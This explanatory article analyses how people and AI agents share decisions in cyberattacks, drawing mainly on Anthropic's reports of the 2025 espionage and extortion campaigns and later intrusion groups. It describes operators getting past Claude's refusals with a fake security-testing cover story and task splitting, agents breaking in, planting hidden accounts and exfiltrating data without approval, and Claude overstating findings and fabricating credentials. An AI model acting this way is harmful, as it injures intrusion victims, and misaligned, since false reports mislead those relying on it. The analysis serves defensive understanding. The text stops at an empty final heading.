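# Partial autonomy in AI-enabled attacks: what people decide and what the model does

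## What is a partly autonomous attack?

A partly autonomous attack is a hostile operation in which people and an artificial intelligence (AI) model share the decisions and the work. For example, a person might pick the victim and approve a few risky steps, while the model looks for a way in, breaks in and sorts what it finds. This falls between two more familiar ideas, a criminal who asks a chatbot for tips and a machine that attacks by itself. Most documented cases are intrusions into computer networks, but people have also used models in influence campaigns, fraud and surveillance. The operator is the person or group that uses the model for the attack, and the operation is the whole attack, from choosing an aim to using whatever the operator gained.

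### The stages of a network intrusion

An intrusion begins when someone who wants something, such as money or a government's secrets, chooses a victim that has it. The operator then does reconnaissance to find out which of the victim's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works for the victim. Next, the operator breaks in, perhaps through an unpatched software flaw or an email that tricks an employee.

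The first computer an attacker compromises rarely holds what they came for, so they collect account names and passwords and use them to log in elsewhere. Moving from one compromised computer to others in the same network is called lateral movement. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes it as pivoting through several systems and accounts to reach an objective, and adds that attackers may prefer legitimate passwords and the network's own tools because these attract less notice. Attackers may repeat their reconnaissance and password collection on each new computer, so the middle of an intrusion is less linear than a list of stages suggests.

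Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's systems, comes near the end of an attack. The attackers then use the results. A spy service reads the stolen data, and criminals sell it, demand money for not publishing it, or sell their access to the network to somebody else. This last stage may need no hacking.

Defenders have a shared vocabulary for most of this in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In a summary by the security company CyberArk, the purpose of "Credential Access" is to steal account names and passwords, and that of "Discovery" is to figure out the victim's environment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the Enterprise part of the catalogue, which covers organisations'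 networks. Older descriptions give 14 tactics because they predate April, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates* for April, 2026).

No ATT&CK tactic covers choosing an aim and a victim or selling stolen data, so an account that follows ATT&CK alone leaves out both ends of an operation. The catalogue has also had trouble recording who makes the decisions. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, mapped 832 accounts that their employer, the AI developer Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions they observed fitted somewhere in ATT&CK. About 69% of the account holders had used the model to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. But the number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. The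 actor with the highest risk score, the group behind an espionage campaign of September 2025, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The researchers thought the group stood out because it used an agent that chained the steps together, and the version of ATT&CK they worked with had no entry for that. The October release has since added AI-enabled techniques, but a catalogue of actions is still an awkward place to record who chose them.

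### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to text. On its own, it can describe a break-in but cannot carry one out, because it only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results without a new instruction for each step.

The model works in a loop. Ordinary software gives it a goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to open a web page or run a program. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the model marks the task as finished, reaches a limit or stops for human input. The scaffold is the code, tools, memory and stored instructions around the model that let it act as an agent. Guru and colleagues expect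 that, as more attackers learn to use models, the scaffold will distinguish the dangerous attackers more than their choice of techniques will.

Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes independence, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes the model's control over its own process and use of tools. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition applies equally to systems that ask permission before every step and systems that never ask.

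So calling a system an "agent" does not specify how much freedom it has. That often depends on a setting in the scaffold, which a user can change without changing the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that newer users turned on fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

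Larger jobs can involve several agents. A lead agent receives the overall goal, splits it into tasks and gives each task to a sub-agent, which may be another instance of the same model with its own instructions. The sub-agents can work at the same time. They report their results to the lead agent, which uses them to choose what to do next. Orchestration means splitting an operation into tasks, assigning them to agents or tools, and choosing what follows.

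Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such an arrangement in the September 2025 case, for which the company is the only first-hand source. Anthropic's model Claude broke the attacks down into tasks like scanning and password checking and passed them to Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents did not have the malicious context. The report also says that the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked the state of the attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and gathered results across sessions. Some of that sounds like the work of ordinary code, so crediting the model with all of the orchestration may overstate its share.

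### Five roles

At each stage of an operation, a person or a model can hold any of five roles.

- **Setting the aim** means deciding what the operation is for.
- **Choosing the target** means picking the victim and, later on, the particular machine or file.
- **Planning** means settling the route: which steps, in which order, and what to try if one fails.
- **Approving** means permitting a step that would otherwise not happen. A point at which the agent stops until a person permits the next step is an approval gate.
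- **Executing** means carrying out the technical steps.

An attack is partly autonomous when a model holds some of the roles at some of the stages and people hold the rest. Whoever sets the operation's aim, targets and limits directs it. A deciding role is held by whoever makes the final decisions in it, so a model that only offers suggestions does not hold the planning role.

Legitimate work with agents gives a reason to keep the roles separate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution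 decisions. A single autonomy score would fall somewhere in the middle and describe neither planning nor execution accurately. The sessions were mostly programming and office work, and a model sorted the decisions, so the percentages can't be applied to attackers, but the method can. Its categories are coarser than the five roles, since "planning" includes much of setting the aim.

### An invented attack in three versions

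Suppose a thief wants to sell the customer records of a chain of furniture shops. (The thief and the shops are invented.)

In the first version he has only a chatbot. He asks how companies of this kind tend to keep their records, gets general advice, and decides which parts of it to believe. He looks around, breaks in and copies the data himself, and the attack stops when he goes to bed. The model holds none of the five roles, but it may have mattered a great deal, because without it he might have given up on the first evening. This effect is called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, all of which a model can increase without acting by itself.

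In the second version the thief has an agent with approval gates. He tells it the name of the chain and what he wants. The agent examines the company's public systems, drafts a plan and stops. He reads the plan and permits the break-in. The agent gets in, gathers passwords and stops again until he lets it move on to other machines. When it finds the customer database, he tells it to take only the most recent records. He has spent a few minutes at the keyboard, but at three points the attack would have ended if he had done nothing. How much control he has depends on how carefully he reads the agent's summaries, which are his only view of the network. If he says yes without reading them, he still formally approves each step, but the agent's plan goes ahead unexamined.

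In the third version he writes his instructions beforehand: the name of the chain, the kind of records he wants, the systems to leave alone, where to put the data and when to give up. He schedules the agent to start at night and goes away. These are standing instructions, which are written orders, configuration or schedules that an operator gives in advance and the agent follows while no person is present. In the morning he has the records and starts looking for a buyer.

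| Role | Chatbot | Agent with approval gates | Agent with standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Thief | Thief | Thief, in advance |
| Choosing the target | Thief | Thief picks the chain; agent proposes the machines | Thief picks the chain, in advance; agent picks the machines |
| Planning | Thief, with advice | Agent drafts, thief can change | Agent, within the written limits |
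| Approving | Thief, by acting | Thief, at each gate | Nobody during the run |
| Executing | Thief | Agent | Agent |

If the file had said "any furniture retailer with weak security" instead of naming a company, the thief would have chosen the type of victim and the agent would have picked the company. The thief would then hold only part of the target role.

Real operators also work from standing instructions. Anthropic describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, that used AI for many tasks, including phishing (tricking people into giving up access to their accounts) and rebuilding its malware after security products had detected it. Anthropic says the operators intervened mainly to edit the stored instruction files, or "skills", that directed these workflows. Its account of how the group used Claude is based on its own records.

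*A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, sorts attacks in a similar way, using the image of a car. The person drives with AI in the passenger seat, the two share responsibility, or AI drives and the person is a passenger who sets the destination. These categories work well as quick labels, but the thief's second and third versions would both fall into the last one, although he decides much more in one version than in the other. The label can also change partway through an operation. Sophos notes that an operator may break in by hand and then leave the rest to an agent, and it places one series of attacks on Mexican government bodies partly under the lightest use of AI and partly under the heaviest. A stage-by-stage profile records who decides and who executes at each stage, so the whole operation doesn't need a single label.

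### Autonomy, automation, capability and harm

A fixed script can also run unattended, starting at midnight, testing ten thousand addresses and writing a report, without making any decisions. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows the distinction between automation and autonomy from robotics. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, as when a robot on an assembly line makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system must adapt its actions in situations that its designers never programmed. In the paper's security example, a traditional scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches a known pattern, while an agent picks out the promising parts of the site, writes something to test them and interprets the outcome. The practical test is how each handles something unexpected, such as a login page it does not recognise. The script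 fails or carries on blindly, while the agent tries another way. Real operations mix the two, as in the thief's third version, where a plain timer starts an agent that then chooses its own steps.

Autonomy is also distinct from capability. Lassiter and Bent report an argument by Feng and colleagues (2025) that autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, capability is how well it performs on tests, and a designer can set the first independently of the second. A very capable model has little autonomy if a person must approve its actions, while a weak model that runs all night unsupervised has a lot, even though it may achieve nothing. Usage data fit this distinction. Anthropic tracked how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it, and found that stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between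 October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and the company concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The figures come from one product and are now almost a year old, but the gap matters for attacks too, because how freely an agent has run so far is weak evidence of how freely it could run.

Autonomy does not measure harm either. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by agents from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine checks that a system was still working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are Claude's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations. If the thief had used the chatbot to rob a hospital by hand, he could have done far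 more harm than his agent did to the furniture shops.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The debate over robotic weapons uses three phrases for the human's position. A person is in the loop when they must act or approve before the operation can continue. Human Rights Watch defined the other two phrases in 2012. With a human on the loop, a robot selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so "without any human input or interaction". Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, matched these phrases to the US Defense Department's terms. The department's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is the on-the-loop weapon, but its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

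In the furniture shop example, the thief is in the loop in the second version. He would be on the loop if the agent ran without gates while he watched its log, ready to stop it. In the third version he is asleep and out of the loop. One operation can include all three positions. For example, the agent could do reconnaissance unsupervised, break in while the thief watches, and wait for his approval before exfiltrating data. The middle position is the least stable because a supervisor may have little chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch counted some supervised weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited, and someone watching an agent that acts several times a second has similarly little chance to override it.

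Writers on cyberattacks use the phrases more loosely. Anthropic wrote of its 2026 cases that "humans remained in the loop by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration." Setting a target before the run begins is direction, and the agent does not have to wait for anyone afterwards. Reviewing exfiltration is a gate only if the review comes before the data leave. Mayoral-Vilches uses a broader definition, which counts a human as in the loop if a person could veto a result at any point, even long after the event. He builds security agents and was arguing against rival products sold as fully autonomous, and a wide definition helps that argument. Because writers can agree on the facts of an operation and still disagree about whether a human was in the loop, it is safer to establish what a person could have stopped, and when.

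All three phrases describe a person's role while the system runs, but a person can also direct an attack before it starts. In the third version, the thief chose the crime, the victim, the data and the limits in enough detail that he could leave for the night. Under a strict reading, he would not meet the 2012 definition of "out of the loop", because he gave the system human input by naming the chain in his file.

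A person can also direct a lot of work with a single instruction. In the programming sessions that Anthropic studied, a typical instruction from someone with expert knowledge of the task led the agent to take about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. That doesn't mean the expert was less in charge, so the time a person spends at the keyboard is a poor guide to who directed an attack.

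The less an operator's instructions specify, the less of the attack the operator directs in advance. If the order is to copy the records of one named company, the agent chooses how to do it. If the order is to rob furniture retailers, the agent also chooses the victim. If the order is to make money, the agent chooses nearly everything, including whether to steal. The operator has set an aim in each case, but in the last it is hard to say that anybody directed the particular break-in that followed.

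## Who did what in the espionage campaign of September 2025?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

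Almost all public knowledge of who did what comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not what its members did without it. The best-known figure, 80 to 90%, is Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the hands-on tasks, and it doesn't show who made which decisions. Anthropic's account of the campaign's six phases is more helpful for that.

### The six phases

The operators' work began before the first phase, when they built the scaffold that connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to outside software. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this scaffold was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labour. After that, an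 operator could enter a target and click a button. So people had decided much of the plan, probably including the order of the phases, before Claude received its first task.

In phase one, the operators chose an organisation to attack. According to Anthropic, the model had almost no part in this choice. The framework then set Claude to work on several targets at once. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing a client's defences. This phase needed no separate approval because a person chose the organisation.

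In phase two, reconnaissance, Claude catalogued each target's systems, examined how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses, with hardly any human guidance. In one of the successful attacks it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases. It could only have done that after breaking in, so the phases evidently overlapped.

It is less clear whether Claude had to stop after reconnaissance. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent the operator a list of what it had found and started penetration testing (trying to get in) only after the operator had reviewed the list. But a worked example from Anthropic shows Claude going from its first scan to a tested exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no human action in between. Practice may have varied between targets.

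In phase three, Claude looked for a usable flaw, wrote the exploit and tested it against the target. It then wrote up its findings and waited until an operator read them and approved the break-in, which Claude carried out. This is the clearest approval step in the campaign, but it came fairly late. Claude's tests had already touched the victim's systems, so the operator was deciding whether to use a way in that seemed to work.

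Phase four covered lateral movement and stolen credentials such as passwords. Once the operators gave permission, Claude collected credentials, tried them on one system after another and worked out what each one opened. Anthropic describes this permission in two ways. In the report's overview, the operators authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement in general. In the passage on phase four, they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second description is right, Claude moved through the less sensitive parts of a network without asking. Either way, Claude chose which machines to try next within the organisation the operators had picked.

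Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in phase five, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. In the worked example for this phase, it also created a hidden account so that the group could return, without a person approving that step first. Afterwards the operator read a summary and approved the final exfiltration targets.

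This approval step only partly controlled what left the victim's network. Claude had already downloaded and analysed the results when the operator saw the summary. Claude runs on servers outside the victim's network, so any record it read had already left. The operator could still decide what else to take and what to keep, which fits Anthropic's description of the decision as one about "data exfiltration scope and retention".

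Phase six, documentation, needed no approval. Throughout the campaign, Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that an operator could resume a run or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic doesn't say what those teams did or whether they used AI, so the public account doesn't cover any use of what the group had stolen.

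According to the full report, people gave approval at three points: before exploitation, before the use of stolen credentials and before final exfiltration. Anthropic's shorter announcement mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for each hacking campaign. Counting the choice of target and a review after reconnaissance would bring the total to five, which is within that range.

The operators may have built the pauses into the framework, or Claude may have asked for approval of its own accord. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models, testified under oath in December 2025. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he wrote that the models "still requested approval" at the three points, which could mean either.

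### Why the tasks looked legitimate

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse openly malicious requests, so the operators had to disguise the attack. They used the cover story about defensive testing and split the work into small tasks.

Splitting an intrusion into separate tasks works because each task is also part of a legitimate security test. A company that hires testers wants them to scan its servers, try its passwords and look for data that they shouldn't be able to reach. The same actions are criminal without the owner's permission. A sub-agent that is asked only to check whether a password works, with no history of how the password was obtained, has very little evidence of whether the owner gave permission. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that many of the programs the group used were the same open-source ones that defenders use, so the tools don't help distinguish an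 attack from a test either.

The group also spread the work over many accounts. According to Graham, separate instances of the model handled parts of the attacks on different targets, and the group sent its traffic through a network that concealed its origin. These measures hid the campaign from Anthropic as well as from the model. Klein told VentureBeat that the attack pattern was visible only in aggregate. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, after one of its automated systems prompted staff to investigate.

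Splitting the work can't explain everything, though, because by Anthropic's account Claude also kept track of the attacks over several days. The instance that handed out the tasks presumably saw much more than the sub-agents did, so the cover story must have mattered more there. It is harder to see how the story stayed believable in phase five. A tester might copy a few records to demonstrate a weakness, but would have little reason to sort a client's secrets by their intelligence value. Anthropic doesn't explain this, and without the prompts nobody outside the company can tell how much information Claude had at that stage.

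### False credentials and false finds

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings in its reports to the operators and occasionally fabricated data. It listed credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham also said that it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

False reports from the agent are a serious problem for an operator who sees the victim's network mainly through those reports. If the agent reports finding an administrator's password, the operator may approve the next step because of it. If the password is false, the group loses time and may leave failed logins for a defender to notice. A false report of valuable documents could lead the operator to use the last approval on worthless data.

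The operators therefore had to check results before relying on them, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. So some of the human review was there to catch the model's errors and had little to do with keeping control. A more reliable model would have given an operator less reason to stop and test a password, for example. The evidence concerns the models of September 2025, so it doesn't show how often newer ones make the same errors.

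It is also unclear how thorough the checks were. Anthropic writes that everything Claude claimed needed careful validation, but in its two worked examples the operator spends at most 20 minutes on a run that took Claude hours. In that time, an operator could read a summary and perhaps try a password, but could hardly verify everything in the summary.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic presents the espionage campaign as an escalation from a case it had published three months earlier. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. Anthropic calls this method "vibe hacking", a term borrowed from security researchers. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In ransom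 notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

In November, Anthropic wrote that humans in the earlier case "remained very much in the loop directing operations". The August report partly supports this. Claude helped the criminal gain higher privileges and move through the network during live break-ins, so a person was evidently present and steering. The criminal had also written a file of standing instructions, which contained a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods of attack and a scheme for prioritising targets.

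But Anthropic also credited Claude with some large decisions. It described the file as only a guide to the criminal's preferences and wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. Claude also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Klein told The Verge at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In one of the simulated session summaries that illustrate the case, the actor had disabled confirmations. If the real sessions were like that, Claude did not have to stop for permission.

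| Role | Espionage campaign | Extortion case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Operators | Criminal |
| Choosing the target | Operators chose organisations; Claude chose machines inside them | Criminal supplied a ranking scheme; Claude's scans turned up candidates |
| Planning | Framework set the phases; Claude planned the steps | Criminal supplied preferred methods; Claude often chose the route |
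| Approving | Operators, at three gates | Anthropic describes no fixed gates; criminal could steer during a session |
| Executing | Claude | Claude, with the criminal taking part |

The two cases differ most clearly in how often a person stepped in. The espionage operators stepped in rarely, but the attack waited for their approval at each gate. The extortionist took part much more often but, according to the August account, let Claude decide which data to take. The espionage operators kept at least the final say over that decision. Anthropic's November contrast between the cases therefore holds for how much people steered the attacks, but is doubtful for how important their decisions were. The emphasis may have changed partly because the extortion case was news in August, whereas by November it served as a baseline for a bigger story.

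### What outside researchers doubted

Criticism of the November report began the day after it came out. The most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files that defenders can search for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in it that a defender could act on. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists these indicators first among the details that good incident reports usually include but this one lacked.

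A security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, asked which tools the group had used and who was at risk, and complained that little of Anthropic's account was verifiable. The Stack pointed out that a month earlier the security company Volexity had published technical evidence about another group that it believed was using language models. BleepingComputer, a technology news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

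Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to make them public. Private sharing helps the defenders who received the indicators, but it doesn't let anyone else check the account.

Even a full public list would have settled only part of the dispute. An internet address can help to show that an attack took place and who was behind it, but not whether a person or a model chose the next machine to attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for more direct evidence of which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated and how often people had to intervene. She suggested that details such as prompts, code samples and failures would help. Anthropic published summaries and estimates on some of these points, but not the underlying records.

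Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Some press coverage also contained errors. VentureBeat cited the full report for the claim that such campaigns used to need 10 to 15 skilled operators, and wrote that the campaign lasted 24 to 48 hours, but neither figure appears in the report.

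The two sides disagreed less about novelty than the tone of their argument suggested. Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham later told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic said the difference was that a model, rather than a team of people, had run the tools. Researchers at New York University had built a similar framework in the laboratory earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

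Academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how significant the model's role was. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found it alarming that the model orchestrated them largely on its own. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

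Mitrokotsa's objection is a good one for much of the campaign, because scripts have scanned networks and tried passwords for years. It is weaker for phase three. If Claude wrote an exploit for a flaw it had just found, it did something a fixed script can't. Anthropic's percentage doesn't separate the two kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much of the campaign a conventional tool could have handled.

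Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He was not a neutral party, since Meta had released open models. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had praised a model's ability to find complex software flaws, using an example in which the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. These criticisms are a reason to want more evidence for the 2025 account, because its only first-hand source is the company that sells the model, but they don't show that the account is wrong.

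It was unclear why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that in their place she would have built something in-house, and concluded that they wanted to be seen. Graham said they probably picked Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. To support the attribution to Chinese state hackers, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups and a list of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

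Office hours are weak evidence of the attackers' nationality, but they help show how people and the model divided the work. An agent that needed no human help could have continued through nights and weekends. If activity mostly stopped outside office hours, the runs probably depended on someone being there to start them or approve the next step. This fits Klein's description of the campaign as "not fully automatic or fully agentic" better than it fits the announcement's claim of an attack "without substantial human intervention".

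### What later sources add

US politicians took up both descriptions. The title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". At the hearing three weeks later, the subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said the campaign showed that complex attacks could now run with little to no human interaction. Graham's written statement was more cautious. He wrote that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points to progress", and compared the arrangement to a team of ten with one person managing it. His sworn testimony made the company's position clearer, but it came from the same company and drew on the same investigation.

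MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, describing the group as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious wording than Anthropic's. The entry maps the campaign to 26 techniques and sub-techniques and cites the same single source for all of them. The details match Anthropic's report, so the entry organises the company's account but does not independently confirm it.

The mapping also leaves out much of what people did. It includes a person's approval before exfiltration, but not the approvals before exploitation and before the use of stolen credentials. It also omits the model's false findings. A reader who relied only on the catalogue would think the campaign more autonomous, and the model more reliable, than Anthropic did.

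Anthropic drew the most criticism for not publishing indicators of compromise, and it has since changed that practice. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that the company's September 2026 threat report included them and that security experts largely applauded it. But the threat report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so its indicators don't make the September 2025 campaign any easier to check.

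## Which decisions have attackers kept since agents took over the work?

In September 2026 Anthropic described five more intrusion campaigns in which people had used Claude. Most of the operators had by then handed much of the hands-on work to agents, but Anthropic concluded that people had still "retained the decisions that matter most to them", and named target selection, monetisation and the review of results. Three cases from other investigators allow us to test this on evidence that Anthropic did not choose. The claim holds up best for monetisation. Operators still chose the victim when they cared who it was, and several gave up much of the reviewing.

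### How the cases came to light

Anthropic warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. This selection probably overrepresents autonomous attacks, since a criminal whose agents work overnight is more striking than one who asks a chatbot to fix his code. In the company's broader study of banned accounts, few account holders had used the model for lateral movement.

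Anthropic is also the only first-hand source for how these five operators used Claude. Microsoft described one group's method of theft in July 2026, which independently supports that part of the account but not how the work was divided between the operators and Claude. Anthropic sees only what passes through its own models. If an operator used another company's model to pick victims or sell stolen data, Anthropic's records could look the same as if the operator had done that work without AI.

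The other cases have a different bias, because some attackers became known through their own mistakes. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* began with a compromised server that an intruder was using to launch further attacks. The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The intruder had also asked the same agent to edit his résumé, which gave his full name, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's threat researchers also worked from prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online.

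Careless operators are therefore probably over-represented. A careful group that runs its own model on its own machines leaves no records with an AI company and no open server for researchers to find. So counting how many of the eight cases fit Anthropic's conclusion would mean little. A single clear exception is more informative, because it shows that at least one attacker has delegated a decision.

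### Two espionage groups

The Russia-linked group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 steered its workflows mainly by editing stored instruction files. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Its agents researched and registered internet domains, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with nobody involved.

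Even so, Anthropic uses this group as its example of operations in which a human made "each individual targeting decision". The two descriptions are compatible if people chose the victims and the automated jobs then kept working on them. But the group also used AI to compile target lists for phishing, so people sometimes chose from a list a model had drawn up. In another part of the campaign, the group took over hotels' guest Wi-Fi through the hotels' suppliers, which exposed every guest who connected. The operators chose which individuals to pursue further only after that, using the stolen information.

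GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes its search for software flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic only identified two of several operators as students. Much of the group's work continued while its members were away:

- Thirteen agents ran on a timer and collected documents from public websites, including US military and government sites.
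- One workflow examined the software of network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.
- Another searched the internet for exposed systems.

The people built these workflows, read their output and joined in for intrusions. Once they had access to a network, an AI assistant listed the machines, collected passwords and moved between computers. Anthropic writes that the group limited its hands-on work to victims inside China, although the automated workflows also covered foreign governments. It also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If both statements are accurate, an automated workflow may have taken those records with no operator at the keyboard. Anthropic doesn't explain how the records were taken.

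### Criminals and a hacktivist

GTG-50014 covers several people whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that the developers had left inside. Most of this person's confirmed break-ins started with credentials from that search or from a similar one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

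Agents did much of the work after the first login. The operators often gave them only a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let them examine the network, write the scripts and work until they finished. In one case, a member broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The data included more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies, collected in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.

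GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking operator who stole from hotel-booking and financial platforms before moving on to AI companies. Anthropic describes two loops. In the "human-directed" loop, the operator kept a file on each target, which set the limits of the attack. Agents did the reconnaissance and exploitation, and the workflow retested their findings, added those that worked to a report and started on the next target. In the "autonomous" loop, the operator aimed a ready-made testing platform at a target's web applications, and agents looked for flaws and exploited them on live systems without supervision.

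The operator set the aim of both loops, and Anthropic mentions no approval gate in either. The first seems to count as human-directed because the operator wrote more instructions beforehand. That is direction through standing instructions, which doesn't put a person in the loop.

GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Sub-agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, and built a dark web search engine where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

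### Three cases from other investigators

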